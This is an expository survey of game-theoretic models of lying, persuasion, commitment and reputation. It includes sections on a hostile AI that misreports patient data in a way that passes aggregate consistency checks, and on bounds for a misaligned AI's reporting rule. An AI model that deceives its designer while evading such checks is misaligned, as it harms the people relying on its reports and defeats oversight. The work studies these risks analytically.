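Suppose the receiver detects a lie with probability d and responds to a detected false claim of m with the action Y. The sender most tempted to make that claim generally expects a loss of d(1 − d)(Y − m)² from it. If her bias is b, telling the truth gives her a loss of b², so she is deterred only if her expected loss from lying is at least that large. Because d(1 − d) is small both when detection is rare and when it is nearly certain, lies are harder to deter in both cases. For b = 0.2, Balbuzanov's conditions allow full revelation if the receiver catches between 20% and 87% of lies, or all of them. Without detection, a sender with the same bias could reveal at most which of two intervals contains the state.

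Better detection can prevent full revelation, because some senders want the receiver to catch them. A low action would not punish senders with the lowest states for claiming slightly more, so the receiver has to deter them by answering a low claim he detects as a lie with a high action. If he detects nearly every lie, a sender who wants that high action can get it by making an absurdly low claim. If he detects every lie (d = 1), he can answer each one with the lowest action, because no lie succeeds and he does not need to threaten a high action.

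Balbuzanov shows that allowing vague claims solves this problem and makes full revelation possible whenever detection is good enough. For example, if senders say "at least 0.1" instead of "0.1", a sender with a high state can't get caught by making a low claim, because the claim is true.

These equilibria still depend on what the receiver would infer from an exposed lie. Because no one lies in a truthful equilibrium, Bayes' rule does not determine that inference. For example, it is not obvious why a receiver who catches a sender falsely claiming 0.1 should conclude that the state is close to 1.

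If checking is expensive, some lies will go unchecked. In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), the receiver decides whether to pay for an inspection. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders who observe the highest states make precise, true claims, and senders who observe the lowest states falsely make the same claims. The receiver inspects these claims at random. Senders in between make a vague claim that he never inspects. He can't deter every lie, because if nobody lied he would have no reason to pay for inspections.

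### Checking a report against known data

A receiver who can't verify a report directly may still have data that the report must match. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study such a check in *Friend or Foe*, where an AI system wants either to help or to hurt its user, the designer. The designer knows what fraction of patients need a treatment. He gives the AI an additional attribute of the patients without knowing how it relates to their need for treatment, and the AI reports the joint distribution of the two. The report must match the known fraction who need treatment and the known frequency of the attribute. The designer treats every group in which, according to the report, at least half of patients need treatment, gaining 1 from each correct treatment and losing 1 from each mistaken one.

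Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the attribute splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, an aligned AI says so, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. But a hostile AI with the same information can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report passes the check. The designer then treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need treatment, and loses 0.6 per patient.

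The check guarantees that the report has the right overall rate, but it doesn't verify which patients make up that rate. To catch the lie, the designer would need outcome data broken down by the attribute, and with that data he wouldn't need to ask the AI.

The check limits how many patients a lie can affect. If 25% need treatment and the attribute singles out 1% of patients, a hostile AI can get at most that 1% treated unnecessarily. To get the other 99% treated, it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, which contradicts the known 25%.

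The designer can therefore control his risk by choosing how large a group the AI can single out. If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, each percentage point added to the group's size raises the possible loss as much as the possible gain. If he thinks the AI is more likely aligned than hostile, he should let it single out as many patients as need treatment. Otherwise, he should tell it nothing. This cut-off of one half is also the critical share for opposed senders when the prior is 1/2 and the receiver's threshold is 50%.

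When between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment, a hostile AI has more room to lie, because it can choose which of the two groups to recommend. The designer then has a useful intermediate option. The table shows his choices when 40% need treatment.

| What the attribute singles out | Payoff in the best case | Payoff in the worst case | Best choice if the chance of a hostile AI is |
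|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The limit is just under 20% because at 20% the AI could claim that half of the remaining 80% need treatment, which would also fit the known rate. If the designer has separate data on several groups of patients in this middle range, he should first restrict the AI in the groups whose rate is furthest from one half. If 65% of a group need treatment, the intermediate option lets the AI single out 30% of them. If 52% do, it can single out only 4%, so most of the help it could give is lost.

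The designer may also know that an attribute can prove a patient needs treatment but can never rule it out. Such an attribute reduces the harm a hostile AI can do, because some of the patients it falsely recommends for treatment will need it anyway. If 30% of patients need treatment, an AI that reports this kind of attribute is worth consulting under Fudenberg and Liang's formula as long as the chance that it is hostile is below 71%.

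These cut-offs assume the most useful possible attribute when the AI is aligned, and the most harmful possible relationship between attribute and need when it is hostile. If the attribute might be useless, an aligned AI can help less, so the designer should tolerate only a smaller chance of hostility. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AI systems to future work, but partial alignment may not make the AI much safer. In the 40% example, an AI that wanted only to get as many patients treated as possible would make the same false report as the hostile one.

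## Persuasion through an institution that may be influenced

A biased sender often speaks through an institution, as when a government publishes forecasts through its central bank or a drug company reports results through a testing laboratory. The sender can set the institution's reporting rule before anyone knows the facts, and the receiver can read that rule. But the receiver can't be sure that each report follows it, because the sender may pressure the institution after learning the facts. Credibility, written χ, is the probability that a report follows the announced rule without interference from the sender. If χ is 1, the model is Bayesian persuasion, and if χ is 0, it is cheap talk.

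### Commitment and concavification

The case of full credibility goes back to *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and the judge convicts if she is at least 50% sure of guilt. She knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including its witnesses and forensic tests, and must report whatever it finds.

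An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. A finding of guilt then leaves the judge exactly 50% sure that the defendant is guilty. She convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

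Commitment here means that the prosecutor can't distort or hide a result once he has it. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this a reasonable approximation where the law requires disclosure, where a school fixes its grading policy in advance, or where medical journals accept only trials that researchers registered before enrolling patients. They also prove that a sender without commitment can never gain more from communication than he could with commitment, so their model gives an upper limit on any sender's gain.

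Concavification uses a graph to find the sender's best rule. In the drug example, the graph plots the sender's payoff against the receiver's probability that the drug works. The payoff is 0 until the probability reaches 75%, where it jumps to 1. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph rises in a straight line from 0 at the left edge to 1 at 75%, then stays flat. The string's height at the prior is the most the sender can get, which is two thirds when the prior is 50%. The sloped part of the string touches the graph at 0 and 75%, the two beliefs that her best rule produces.

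This works because the receiver's beliefs must average to his prior, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. Beliefs of 0 and 75% average to 50% if the higher one occurs two thirds of the time, so the receiver prescribes two thirds of all drugs. This is the earlier rule, under which the sender misreports a third of the bad drugs.

In cheap talk, all the messages a sender uses must give her the same payoff. The receiver's beliefs after those messages must also average to the prior of 50%. Beliefs that each give the sender a payoff of 1 can't average to 50%, so she gets nothing.

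### A central bank under pressure

Between these extremes, the receiver knows the reporting rule but suspects interference. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) illustrates this with a national leader who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 in a good economy and loses 1/4 in a bad one. The firm therefore makes a large investment if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, no investment if it is less than 25% sure, and a small one in between. The leader gets 2 from a large investment, 1 from a small one and 0 from none. Without a report, the firm is 50% sure that the economy is good, so it makes a small investment.

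The leader announces a rule for the central bank's report. With probability χ, the bank follows the rule. Otherwise, the leader, who by then knows the state of the economy, chooses the message. The firm sees the message but not who chose it.

With full credibility and a prior of 50%, the leader does best if the bank reports "high" in three quarters of good economies and a quarter of bad ones, and "medium" otherwise. A "high" report raises the probability of a good economy to 75%, where the leader gets 2, and a "medium" report lowers it to 25%, where she gets 1. The two reports are equally likely, so she gets 3/2 on average.

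Now suppose χ is 2/3. Whenever the leader chooses the message, she chooses "high", so a third of bad economies produce "high" even if the bank's own rule never does. For the firm to be 75% sure after "high", that message must be at least three times as common in good economies as in bad ones. Even if every good economy produces "high", at most a third of bad ones can, and the leader's interference already accounts for that third. The bank's rule must therefore fully reveal the state, producing "high" in every good economy and in no bad one. The firm then sees "high" and makes a large investment two thirds of the time, and invests nothing the rest of the time, so average investment is 4/3.

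The cut-off of 2/3 follows from the critical biased share. A bank with a fully revealing rule acts like an honest sender with probability χ and an upward-biased one with probability 1 − χ. With a prior of 1/2 and a threshold of 3/4, the receiver can tolerate a biased share of at most 1/3, so χ must be at least 2/3. If χ is lower, no rule can produce a large investment, and the leader prefers an uninformative report, which guarantees her the small investment.

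When χ is 3/4 or more, the leader's interference produces "high" in at most a quarter of bad economies, which is no more than the full-credibility rule allowed. She can keep the overall pattern of reports the same by making the announced rule stricter, so she still gets 3/2.

When χ is between 2/3 and 3/4, interference alone produces too many false "high" reports for that. To keep "high" believable, the bank has to report more good economies as "high", which leaves fewer for "medium". After "medium", the firm would then be less than 25% sure that the economy is good, so the bank has to report some bad economies as "low", after which the firm invests nothing. The leader's best payoff in this range is 2χ.

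The table shows rules that give the leader her best payoff. The percentages for the bank's rule and the firm's profit at intermediate credibility are calculated from the model.

| Credibility (χ) | Bank's rule in a good economy | Bank's rule in a bad economy | Average investment | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% "high", 25% "medium" | 25% "high", 75% "medium" | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 67% "high", 33% "medium" | always "medium" | 1.5 | 0.25 |
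| 0.70 | 86% "high", 14% "medium" | 43% "medium", 57% "low" | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 | always "high" | always "low" | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 0.67 | uninformative | uninformative | 1 | 0.25 |

Lipnowski and colleagues solve the general model with a modified version of the string picture. When the sender interferes, she sends the message worth most to her, so no message in the bank's rule can be worth more than the one she sends. They therefore cap the graph at that message's value before stretching the string over it. They also require the most valuable messages to appear in every state at least as often as the sender interferes.

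### When the receiver gains from lower credibility

The firm earns most when credibility, χ, is 2/3. With full credibility it earns 0.25, the same as with no report, because the leader's rule gives it just enough information to get the investment she wants. With less credibility, she has to let the bank report more bad news so that the firm will believe the good news.

Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust and show that, for almost all receiver preferences, it occurs at some prior and some level of credibility. The exception is when the sender can always do her best with messages that either prove the state or get her favourite action. The drug example falls under this exception because the sender's messages leave the receiver's belief at 0 or 75%. Her bad news already proves that the drug doesn't work, so lower credibility can't force her to reveal more.

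That example has the two-state, two-action structure that Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) tested in the laboratory in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*. The receiver gains nothing at any level of credibility. If the sender interferes with a sixth of reports, she announces a rule that misreports a fifth of the bad drugs, which brings the total share of bad drugs misreported back to a third. In the earlier model of a single report, the receiver gained 0.25 per case when a sixth of senders were biased. The honest senders in that model told the whole truth, whereas an independent institution here follows a rule that the biased sender wrote.

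The benefit of lower credibility also depends on who writes the rule. If the law required the central bank to reveal the state fully, the firm's profit would be χ/2 for any χ of at least 2/3, so the firm would always gain from more credibility. Even at χ = 0.6, it would earn 0.325, compared with 0.25 when the leader writes the rule. The leader wouldn't choose full disclosure there, because it would reduce average investment from 1 to 0.7. Productive mistrust is therefore a poor argument for weakening an institution if someone other than the sender can set its rule.

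The model so far assumes that the sender cares only about the receiver's action. Lipnowski and colleagues report that Min (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*, lets the sender's preferences depend on the state too, and shows that a higher chance of commitment never hurts the sender. In Crawford and Sobel's model with a uniform state and quadratic losses, both parties do better with some chance of commitment than with none. Min derives this result from the work on noisy talk, in which random errors made communication easier. The central-bank example is consistent with this result, since the firm gains when credibility rises to 2/3 and loses only when it rises further.

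### Sudden losses of trust

At χ = 2/3 the leader gets 4/3, but if credibility is even slightly lower she gets 1. In the drug example, the sender's payoff falls from 2/3 to zero at the same level of credibility. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that this kind of collapse happens at some prior and some level of credibility whenever sender and receiver are in conflict, meaning that in at least one state the sender would not get her favourite action by revealing the truth. Without conflict, she gets her favourite action in every state by telling the truth, so commitment doesn't benefit her.

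The drop is sudden because a receiver with a few distinct actions either believes a message enough to take the sender's favourite action or does not. Near the cut-off, the sender has already made her rule as truthful as possible, so she cannot offset a further loss of credibility.

When χ is just below 1, the sender's payoff stays close to its full-commitment level, provided the receiver will take the sender's favourite action without having ruled out any state. Almost all preferences meet this condition, so collapses at full credibility are rare. A receiver who insisted on certainty before prescribing a drug would not meet it, and the slightest chance of interference would stop him from prescribing.

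That result shows that the sender's payoff is safe when the institution is very close to fully credible, but that may require more credibility than any real institution could achieve. A receiver who needs to be 99% sure meets the condition, but his critical share is still only 1 in 99.

It also matters when the sender interferes. In the drug example, interference does no harm when the drug works, because the sender would have the institution tell the truth. If she interferes with 40% of reports on bad drugs and none on good ones, the average is only 20%, well below the critical share. But a favourable report can then raise the receiver's belief to at most 71%, so he doesn't act. An institution that is usually independent can therefore lose its influence if pressure comes mainly when the news is bad. Lipnowski and colleagues extend their general results to cases where credibility varies with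 the state.

These calculations also assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, examine what happens without this assumption. They imagine a judge who considers life imprisonment and the death penalty equally good sentences, and a prosecutor who prefers an acquittal to a death sentence. If the judge chose death whenever she was indifferent, the prosecutor would do best to reveal nothing.

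Such cases are unusual. If every action the receiver might take is strictly best for him at some belief, the sender can give him slightly more information than he needs and lose almost nothing. Her full-commitment payoff is then the only equilibrium payoff, and it survives slightly imperfect commitment.

### Tampering that leaves the totals unchanged

Sometimes the receiver can't see whether individual reports follow the rule, but he can see how often the institution sends each message, as when universities publish grade distributions. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) call the sender's announced rule credible if she couldn't gain by departing from it in a way that leaves these frequencies unchanged.

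In one example, 30% of used cars are good, and a buyer wants a car only if he is at least 50% sure it is good. If the seller could commit to a rule for passing cars, she would pass every good car and three sevenths of the bad ones, so 60% of cars would pass. She earns 2 from any sale, and an unsold car is worth 1 to her if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Without commitment, she would therefore gain by failing the good cars and passing an equal number of bad ones instead. The buyer would still see 60% of cars pass, and she would sell as many cars while keeping the good ones. She would gain from the same kind of swap under any rule that leads to a sale, so she sells no cars.

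A school that certifies students to employers may face the same proportions and the same threshold. Suppose it earns 2 when an employer hires an able student, 1 when an employer hires a weak one, and nothing when a student isn't hired. Certifying weak students in place of able ones would now reduce the school's earnings, so the rule is credible. In general, frequencies help when both sides gain more from a deal as quality rises, and they fail when higher quality makes the buyer more eager to trade and the seller less eager.

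The sender in the drug example is between these two cases. She cares only about the number of prescriptions, so she gains nothing from a swap, and Lin and Liu show that every rule is credible for such a sender. If the receiver can see that she calls exactly two thirds of drugs "favourable", she can keep to her best persuasion rule without any other commitment.

That helps her but not him, because her best rule leaves him indifferent. If he could insist that she call only half of the drugs "favourable", a fully truthful rule would also be credible, and he would learn everything. But she is merely indifferent to swapping good drugs for bad ones, so she would make the swap if she gained even slightly more from prescriptions of bad drugs. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the hostile AI gained from getting the wrong patients treated, so it made this kind of swap and still passed a check on overall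 rates.

### Extra experiments in private

A sender can also follow her announced rule and still mislead the receiver by running further tests and hiding the bad results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model this in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. Their motivating example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after approval and conceal or delay the findings. In the model, the sender commits to a first, public experiment. She can then run more in private, up to a limit that only she knows, and disclose whichever results she likes, but she can't falsify any.

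If the receiver knows how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender's freedom to run them makes no difference. For example, a sender who can run three extra experiments can run three uninformative ones and show the receiver all the results, which proves that she is hiding nothing.

If the receiver doesn't know the limit, the outcome depends on the beliefs the sender's best public experiment creates. In the drug example, these are 0 and 75%. At 0 no further test can help her, and at 75% she already gets the prescription. She therefore has no reason to test further, so there is an equilibrium in which she gets her full-commitment payoff, whatever the receiver believes about the limit.

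In the central-bank example, the leader's best rule sometimes leaves the firm 25% sure that the economy is good, so the firm makes a small investment. She could do better by commissioning a second study and publishing it only if it proved the economy was good. The firm expects her to do this if she can, so if no second study appears, it takes that as bad news. Its belief falls below 25%, and it invests nothing.

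Dai and colleagues prove that the receiver's uncertainty about the sender's limit can prevent her from getting her full-commitment payoff. Suppose she prefers higher actions, better states call for higher actions, and her best experiment creates a belief at which she would gain by proving some state. Then no equilibrium gives her the full-commitment payoff when the receiver considers many different limits reasonably likely. If he is almost certain of the limit, she can still get close to that payoff in some equilibrium.

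In one of the paper's examples, the receiver takes action 0 if his probability of the good state is below 1/3, action 2 if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and action 3 if it is above 2/3. The sender's payoff equals his action. With a prior of 20%, she would get 1.2 on average under full commitment and 0.6 under full disclosure. Now suppose she may be able to run one extra experiment. By the paper's formula, she can get at most 1.05 if the receiver thinks there is a one-half chance that she can run it, and at most 1.0 if he thinks the chance is two-thirds.

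The receiver may benefit from his uncertainty about the limit. If he thinks it could be any number, however large, there is an equilibrium in which the sender fully reveals the state in her first experiment, because he would otherwise assume the worst about anything she left unproven. The same game can also have equilibria in which she gets nearly her full-commitment payoff.

The negative results for the sender hold only if the receiver accepts proof of a state even when he didn't expect any. Dai and colleagues note that the sender can sometimes recover her full-commitment payoff under a looser equilibrium concept that lets him ignore unexpected proof.

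### A misaligned AI that commits to a rule

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study how much a person can learn from a single misaligned AI system that commits to a reporting rule. The state is a string of n bits that the AI sees and the human has to guess. The human tries to guess as many bits correctly as possible, while the AI tries to get him to guess 1 as often as possible. With one bit, this is the prosecutor's problem.

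If the bits are independent, the AI's best rule leaves the human no better off than having no AI. Suppose there are ten bits and each has a 30% chance of being 1. On his own, the human would guess 0 every time and get seven right on average. If the AI applies the prosecutor's rule to each bit separately, the human on average guesses 1 for six bits and still gets seven right.

When the bits are correlated, a message that misleads him about one bit may reveal another, so he can gain something. Yachbes and Tardos prove that if he would get R₀ of the n bits right on his own, he gets at most (n + R₀)/2 right under any rule that is best for the AI. At least half of the errors he would have made on his own remain. Because he can always get at least half of the bits right by himself, the AI can increase his score by at most 50%.

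The proof bounds the combined score of the human and the AI. Both can score on a bit that is 1, but only one can score on a bit that is 0, because the human is right if he guesses 0 and the AI benefits if he guesses 1. Their expected combined score is therefore at most n plus the expected number of 1s, and the human's expected score is at most that bound minus the AI's expected score.

The AI can always guarantee itself a substantial share by showing the human two strings, the true one and a decoy drawn at random from the prior, without saying which is which. The human considers them equally likely, so he is willing to guess 1 wherever either string has a 1. The AI's best rule must do at least as well for the AI as this one, which limits the human's score.

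Yachbes and Tardos don't know whether 50% is the true maximum gain. The largest gain they construct is about 26%, in a six-bit example where the human gets 3.1 bits right alone and 3.9 with the AI's help. They prove a tighter limit for bits that are close to independent. They leave competition between several AI systems to future work.

These bounds limit how useful a misaligned AI can be, but they don't guarantee that it will be useful at all. The human is guaranteed only to do no worse than R₀ on average, and only if he knows the AI's rule and interprets its messages correctly. The assumption that the AI commits to that rule may be easier to justify. Its payoff depends only on what the human guesses, so by Lin and Liu's result he could hold it to the rule by observing how often it sends each message over many cases. This would not work if the AI also gained from his mistakes.

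## How reputation restrains a biased sender

A biased sender who expects to advise the same receiver again has a reason to tell the truth, even if she faces no direct penalty for lying and nobody checks her reports in advance. Suppose the receiver in the drug example keeps the same adviser and faces a new drug each round. Each drug works or fails independently of the others, and he learns at the end of the round whether it worked. He then revises his belief about the adviser, so the biased share, β, changes from round to round.

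The receiver learns whether the sender is honest only from her reports on bad drugs, because honest and upward-biased senders both call a good drug "favourable". Suppose he initially puts a 50% chance on her being honest and expects a biased sender to lie about two thirds of bad drugs. An honest sender always reports a bad drug truthfully and a biased one does so a third of the time, so each true report about a bad drug triples the odds that she is honest. His belief that she is honest rises to 75% after one such report, 90% after two and 96% after three, but falls to zero after a single lie.

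A true report improves a sender's reputation only if the receiver thinks a biased sender might have lied. If the receiver expects even biased senders to tell the truth for now, a true report doesn't change his belief about whether the sender is biased.

### Building trust and spending it

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender whose motives he doesn't know. She may be a friend, who shares his interests and reports truthfully, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed to his. The stakes differ between rounds. While they are low, the enemy also tells the truth, to keep the receiver's trust for a decision that matters more. When the stakes are high enough, she gives up her reputation to profit from one lie, and he doesn't believe her again.

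The drug example shows the same pattern with two rounds. Suppose a prescription is worth 1 to a biased sender in the first round and 3 in the second, and the receiver's gains and losses also triple. If a fifth of senders are biased, all the biased senders tell the truth about a bad drug in the first round, giving up 1 to keep the chance of gaining 3 in the second. The receiver therefore learns nothing about which kind of sender he has. The biased share is still a fifth, below the critical share of a third, so he follows a favourable report in the second round, when biased senders lie about every bad drug.

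If half of senders are biased, a single report would have no influence. With two rounds, only half of the biased senders lie about a bad drug in the first round. A favourable report then leaves the receiver 80% sure that the drug works, and he acts on it. A true report about a bad drug lowers the probability that the sender is biased to one third, and the receiver acts on the next favourable report with probability 1/3. A biased sender is therefore indifferent between a payoff of 1 now and a one-third chance of 3 later. The receiver gains 0.125 on average, all of it in the first round.

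The receiver does worse if the larger decision comes first, because biased senders then have more to gain from lying in the first round. His average gain over the two rounds falls to about 0.04. Starting with small decisions helps him, but a good record on them is weak evidence of how the sender will behave on a large one.

### When an honest mistake looks like a lie

In these examples the sender knows the state, so one false report exposes her. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) contrasts its model with that of Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992), in which the strategic sender's interests oppose the receivers' in every state. Bénabou and Laroque's senders have private information about an asset and can profit by misleading the market. This information is noisy, so even an honest sender is sometimes wrong, and investors who discover a false report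 can't tell whether the sender lied.

Suppose senders in the drug example receive information that is right 90% of the time, and a biased sender misreports a fifth of her unfavourable findings. An honest sender mistakenly gives favourable reports on 10% of bad drugs, while a biased one gives them on 28%, partly by mistake and partly by lying. If the receiver initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the sender is biased, one false favourable report raises this to 41%. Five correct reports about bad drugs then bring it back below 20%, so she can lie again and her reputation will be no worse than it was after the first false report.

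A biased sender can therefore manipulate the receiver many times, because no sequence of reports proves that she is biased. But if she keeps lying at this rate, the receiver will grow more suspicious, and after roughly 50 bad drugs would be 99% sure that she is biased. Mathevet and colleagues cite a general result that a strategic sender eventually loses her reputation in equilibrium, although this may happen too late to affect her payoff much.

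In the two older models, the honest sender is either a friend who shares the receiver's goals (Sobel) or a behavioural type who always reports her information, right or wrong (Bénabou and Laroque). Neither distorts her reports to protect her reputation, as an unbiased sender might if the receiver could mistake her errors for lies.

### Very patient senders

If the receiver knows that the sender is biased and how much she loses by lying, the sender in the drug example can get prescriptions for at most half of the drugs, however patient she is. She therefore can't earn her commitment payoff, which is prescriptions for two thirds of all drugs, by sticking to the best persuasion rule round after round.

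*Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) explains this limit, which comes from earlier work on repeated games. The receiver acts on a favourable report only if the sender sometimes calls bad drugs "unfavourable". Whenever she is willing to tell the truth about a bad drug, doing so must serve her at least as well as lying. Her strategy therefore earns her no more than always telling the truth about bad drugs, which would get her prescriptions only for the good ones. The receiver can see each lie but not how likely she was to tell it. To stop her from lying too often, he must sometimes punish her even when she has lied no more often than she should, and those punishments cancel what she would have gained from lying.

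Receivers' doubt about the sender's type can remove the limit. In the model of Mathevet and colleagues, the sender may be a behavioural type who lies about a fixed share of bad cases. A strategic sender can imitate this type until receivers expect its behaviour. If the type lies slightly less often than the best persuasion rule does, a very patient strategic sender therefore earns nearly her commitment payoff in every equilibrium. If the only type she can imitate is fully honest, imitation guarantees her a prescription in about half of cases in the drug example, instead of two thirds.

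The biased sender doesn't simply copy the behavioural type. Mathevet and colleagues combine proofs with computer calculations to find what she does in the equilibrium that is best for her. She is more likely to tell the truth when her reputation is low, and generally lies more as it improves. When her reputation is very high, she lies about every bad case and the receiver still follows her advice.

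A sender can also make the mistake of imitating a type whose rule is too close to the ideal. The ideal rule leaves the receiver only just willing to act, so a little doubt about whether the sender is following it is enough to stop him. For any fixed degree of patience, a sender who imitates such a type does no better than one with no reputation to build, unless her reputation is already extremely high.

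The receiver may gain little from the sender's reputation. Mathevet and colleagues prove that if the sender lies more as her reputation improves and is sufficiently patient, she and her receivers behave almost exactly as in Bayesian persuasion for any given number of early rounds. Reputation then gives her the benefits of commitment without making her honest, and in the drug example the receiver gains almost nothing.

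Pei shows that a sender can earn a similar payoff without behavioural types. Every sender in his basic model is strategic and would lie to a receiver who believed her. Senders differ in their lying costs, which only they know. If the highest cost that receivers consider possible is close to the gain from a successful lie, there is an equilibrium in which every type, including one with no lying cost, earns close to her commitment payoff.

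Suppose, as in the prosecutor example, that 30% of cases are good and the receiver acts if he is at least 50% sure that a case is good. A sender with no lying cost earns 0.30 if receivers know she has none, and 0.60 with commitment. By Pei's formula, she can earn 0.49 if receivers think her cost might be as high as half the gain from a lie, and 0.58 if they think it might be as high as nine tenths of that gain.

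She manages this by repeatedly damaging her reputation with lies and rebuilding it with true reports. Even the type with the highest lying cost sometimes lies, so a single lie doesn't destroy the sender's reputation. How often she can lie depends on how much each true report restores. In the drug example, the receiver follows favourable reports only if he expects her to lie about at most a third of bad drugs, so he expects the truth about a bad drug at least twice as often as a lie. Since his belief about her can't rise or fall on average, a true report about a bad drug can improve her reputation by at most half as much as a lie harms it. She therefore needs about two such reports for every lie, the same ratio as in the persuasion rule. If she lies more often, her reputation declines until receivers stop learning about her, and she earns less.

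This result requires receivers who see all past states and reports, a sender who cares a great deal about the future, and some type whose behaviour makes the other types harder to identify. Unlike the result on imitating a behavioural type, it shows only that a good equilibrium exists, so the same patient sender could also end up in a worse one.

### When ethical senders hurt the others

In Pei's model, if receivers think that some senders are truly ethical, meaning that those senders would lose more than they gain by lying, the other senders can end up worse off.

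To earn their commitment payoffs, the less ethical senders have to lie often without revealing their type. They can do this only if some ethical type also lies occasionally, although each lie leaves her worse off. Suppose there is a single ethical type, who gains 1 when the receiver takes the favourable action and loses c when she lies. If c is 2, following the persuasion rule gives her a payoff of exactly zero. If c is higher, she won't lie often enough for the others to reach their commitment payoffs.

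Adding a second ethical type can stop the other types from reaching their commitment payoffs. Under Pei's condition, they can reach those payoffs only if c₁(c* − 1) is at most 2, where c₁ is the highest lying cost and c* is the lowest among the ethical types. With one ethical type whose cost is 1.5, the expression is 0.75 and the condition holds. If receivers also consider a cost of 5 possible, the expression rises to 2.5 and the condition fails.

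The new type matters because the sender with a cost of 1.5 can imitate her. The new type is more ethical, so in equilibrium she must be compensated for any lies she tells. Behaving as she does is worth even more to the sender with a cost of 1.5, who minds lying less. That sender therefore has a better alternative to lying at a loss, and she lies less, which leaves the less ethical senders with less cover.

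The condition depends on which costs receivers consider possible, not on how likely they are, because an extremely patient sender has time to benefit from even a slight chance that she is the right type. It may not apply to an adviser who expects only a few more rounds.

### A reputation for keeping promises

It is often hard to establish afterwards whether a report was true, but it may be easier to see whether someone did what she announced. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) studies reputations for keeping one's word. In its model, an honest player chooses her announcements strategically but keeps her word whenever she can, while an opportunistic player is free to break hers.

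In their example, a firm's costs are low or high with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. When a customer buys, high quality earns the firm 1 if costs are low and −1 if they are high. Low quality earns it 2, but customers won't buy if they expect low quality. A firm with a reputation for always supplying high quality would earn 0 on average. A firm with a reputation for keeping promises could promise high quality only when costs were low and earn 1/2 on average.

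Fudenberg and colleagues show that a sufficiently patient player, whether honest or opportunistic, earns at least about her commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The result has two main conditions. Every set of possible actions must sometimes be all she can choose from, as when illness prevents a contractor from doing good work. And when she makes an announcement, she must usually know what she will be able to do.

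The first condition makes promises harder to keep, but it is needed because there are equilibria in which the firm earns nothing if it can always supply either quality. If an honest firm can sometimes supply only one quality, it has to announce that quality at those times, so customers can't dismiss any announcement as one that an honest firm would never make.

The second condition keeps honest players from looking dishonest. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers and then found that unexpected foreign losses had wiped out the surplus. If such surprises are common, observers learn little about a person from a broken promise.

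Customers in the model see only whether the firm kept its word in the past. If they could see all its earlier promises and actions, the firm could earn less than its commitment payoff in some equilibrium. To seem honest, it would then have to make the promises an honest firm would make, as well as keep them.

A reputation for reporting the state truthfully doesn't give the same guarantee. The firm could always tell the truth about its costs and still supply low quality, and in one equilibrium it does so and nobody buys. A true report is more useful in the drug example, because the receiver needs to know only the state and chooses the action himself.

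### Punishments that hurt both sides

Repeated play can also support truthful reports when everyone knows the sender is biased. The receiver can follow her advice until he catches her lying, then ignore her from then on. In the drug example, lying about a bad drug earns her 1 now and nothing later, while telling the truth earns her 1/2 on average in every later round. She tells the truth if a payoff next round is worth at least two thirds as much to her as the same payoff today.

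Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, object that the receiver wouldn't want to carry out this threat to stop listening after a lie. He would lose good advice and the sender would lose prescriptions, so both would rather forgive the lie and start again. If the sender expects this, the threat doesn't deter her.

They therefore consider only equilibria in which the sender and receiver never both prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. They prove, under a technical continuity condition, that if the players' interests conflict at all and the receiver has a different best action in each state, no such equilibrium gives the receiver a payoff close to what he would get from full truth. A punishment for the sender must leave the receiver at least as well off as before, or he would agree to drop it. If he was already getting the full benefit of truthful reports,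 he can stay as well off only by continuing to believe truthful reports, and then the sender can lie again.

The receiver can avoid this problem by taking less than the full benefit of the sender's reports when he isn't punishing her. In the drug example, their conditions mean he must prescribe at least a seventh of the drugs that she has truthfully told him are bad. If she lies, he punishes her by ignoring three sevenths of her favourable reports for a time. He loses no more from this than he did from the bad prescriptions, so he has no reason to call off the punishment. His average gain is at most 2/7, or about 0.29, compared with 0.5 from acting on truthful reports in his own interest. Alternatively, she can lie about a seventh of the bad drugs, and he can knowingly prescribe them anyway.

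Both versions leave the receiver better off than in a single round with a sender he knows to be biased, where he gains nothing. But he has to choose between truthful reports that he doesn't fully use and reports that aren't fully truthful. In Crawford and Sobel's model with repeated rounds, under an efficient agreement of this kind, the receiver chooses an action between his ideal and the sender's.

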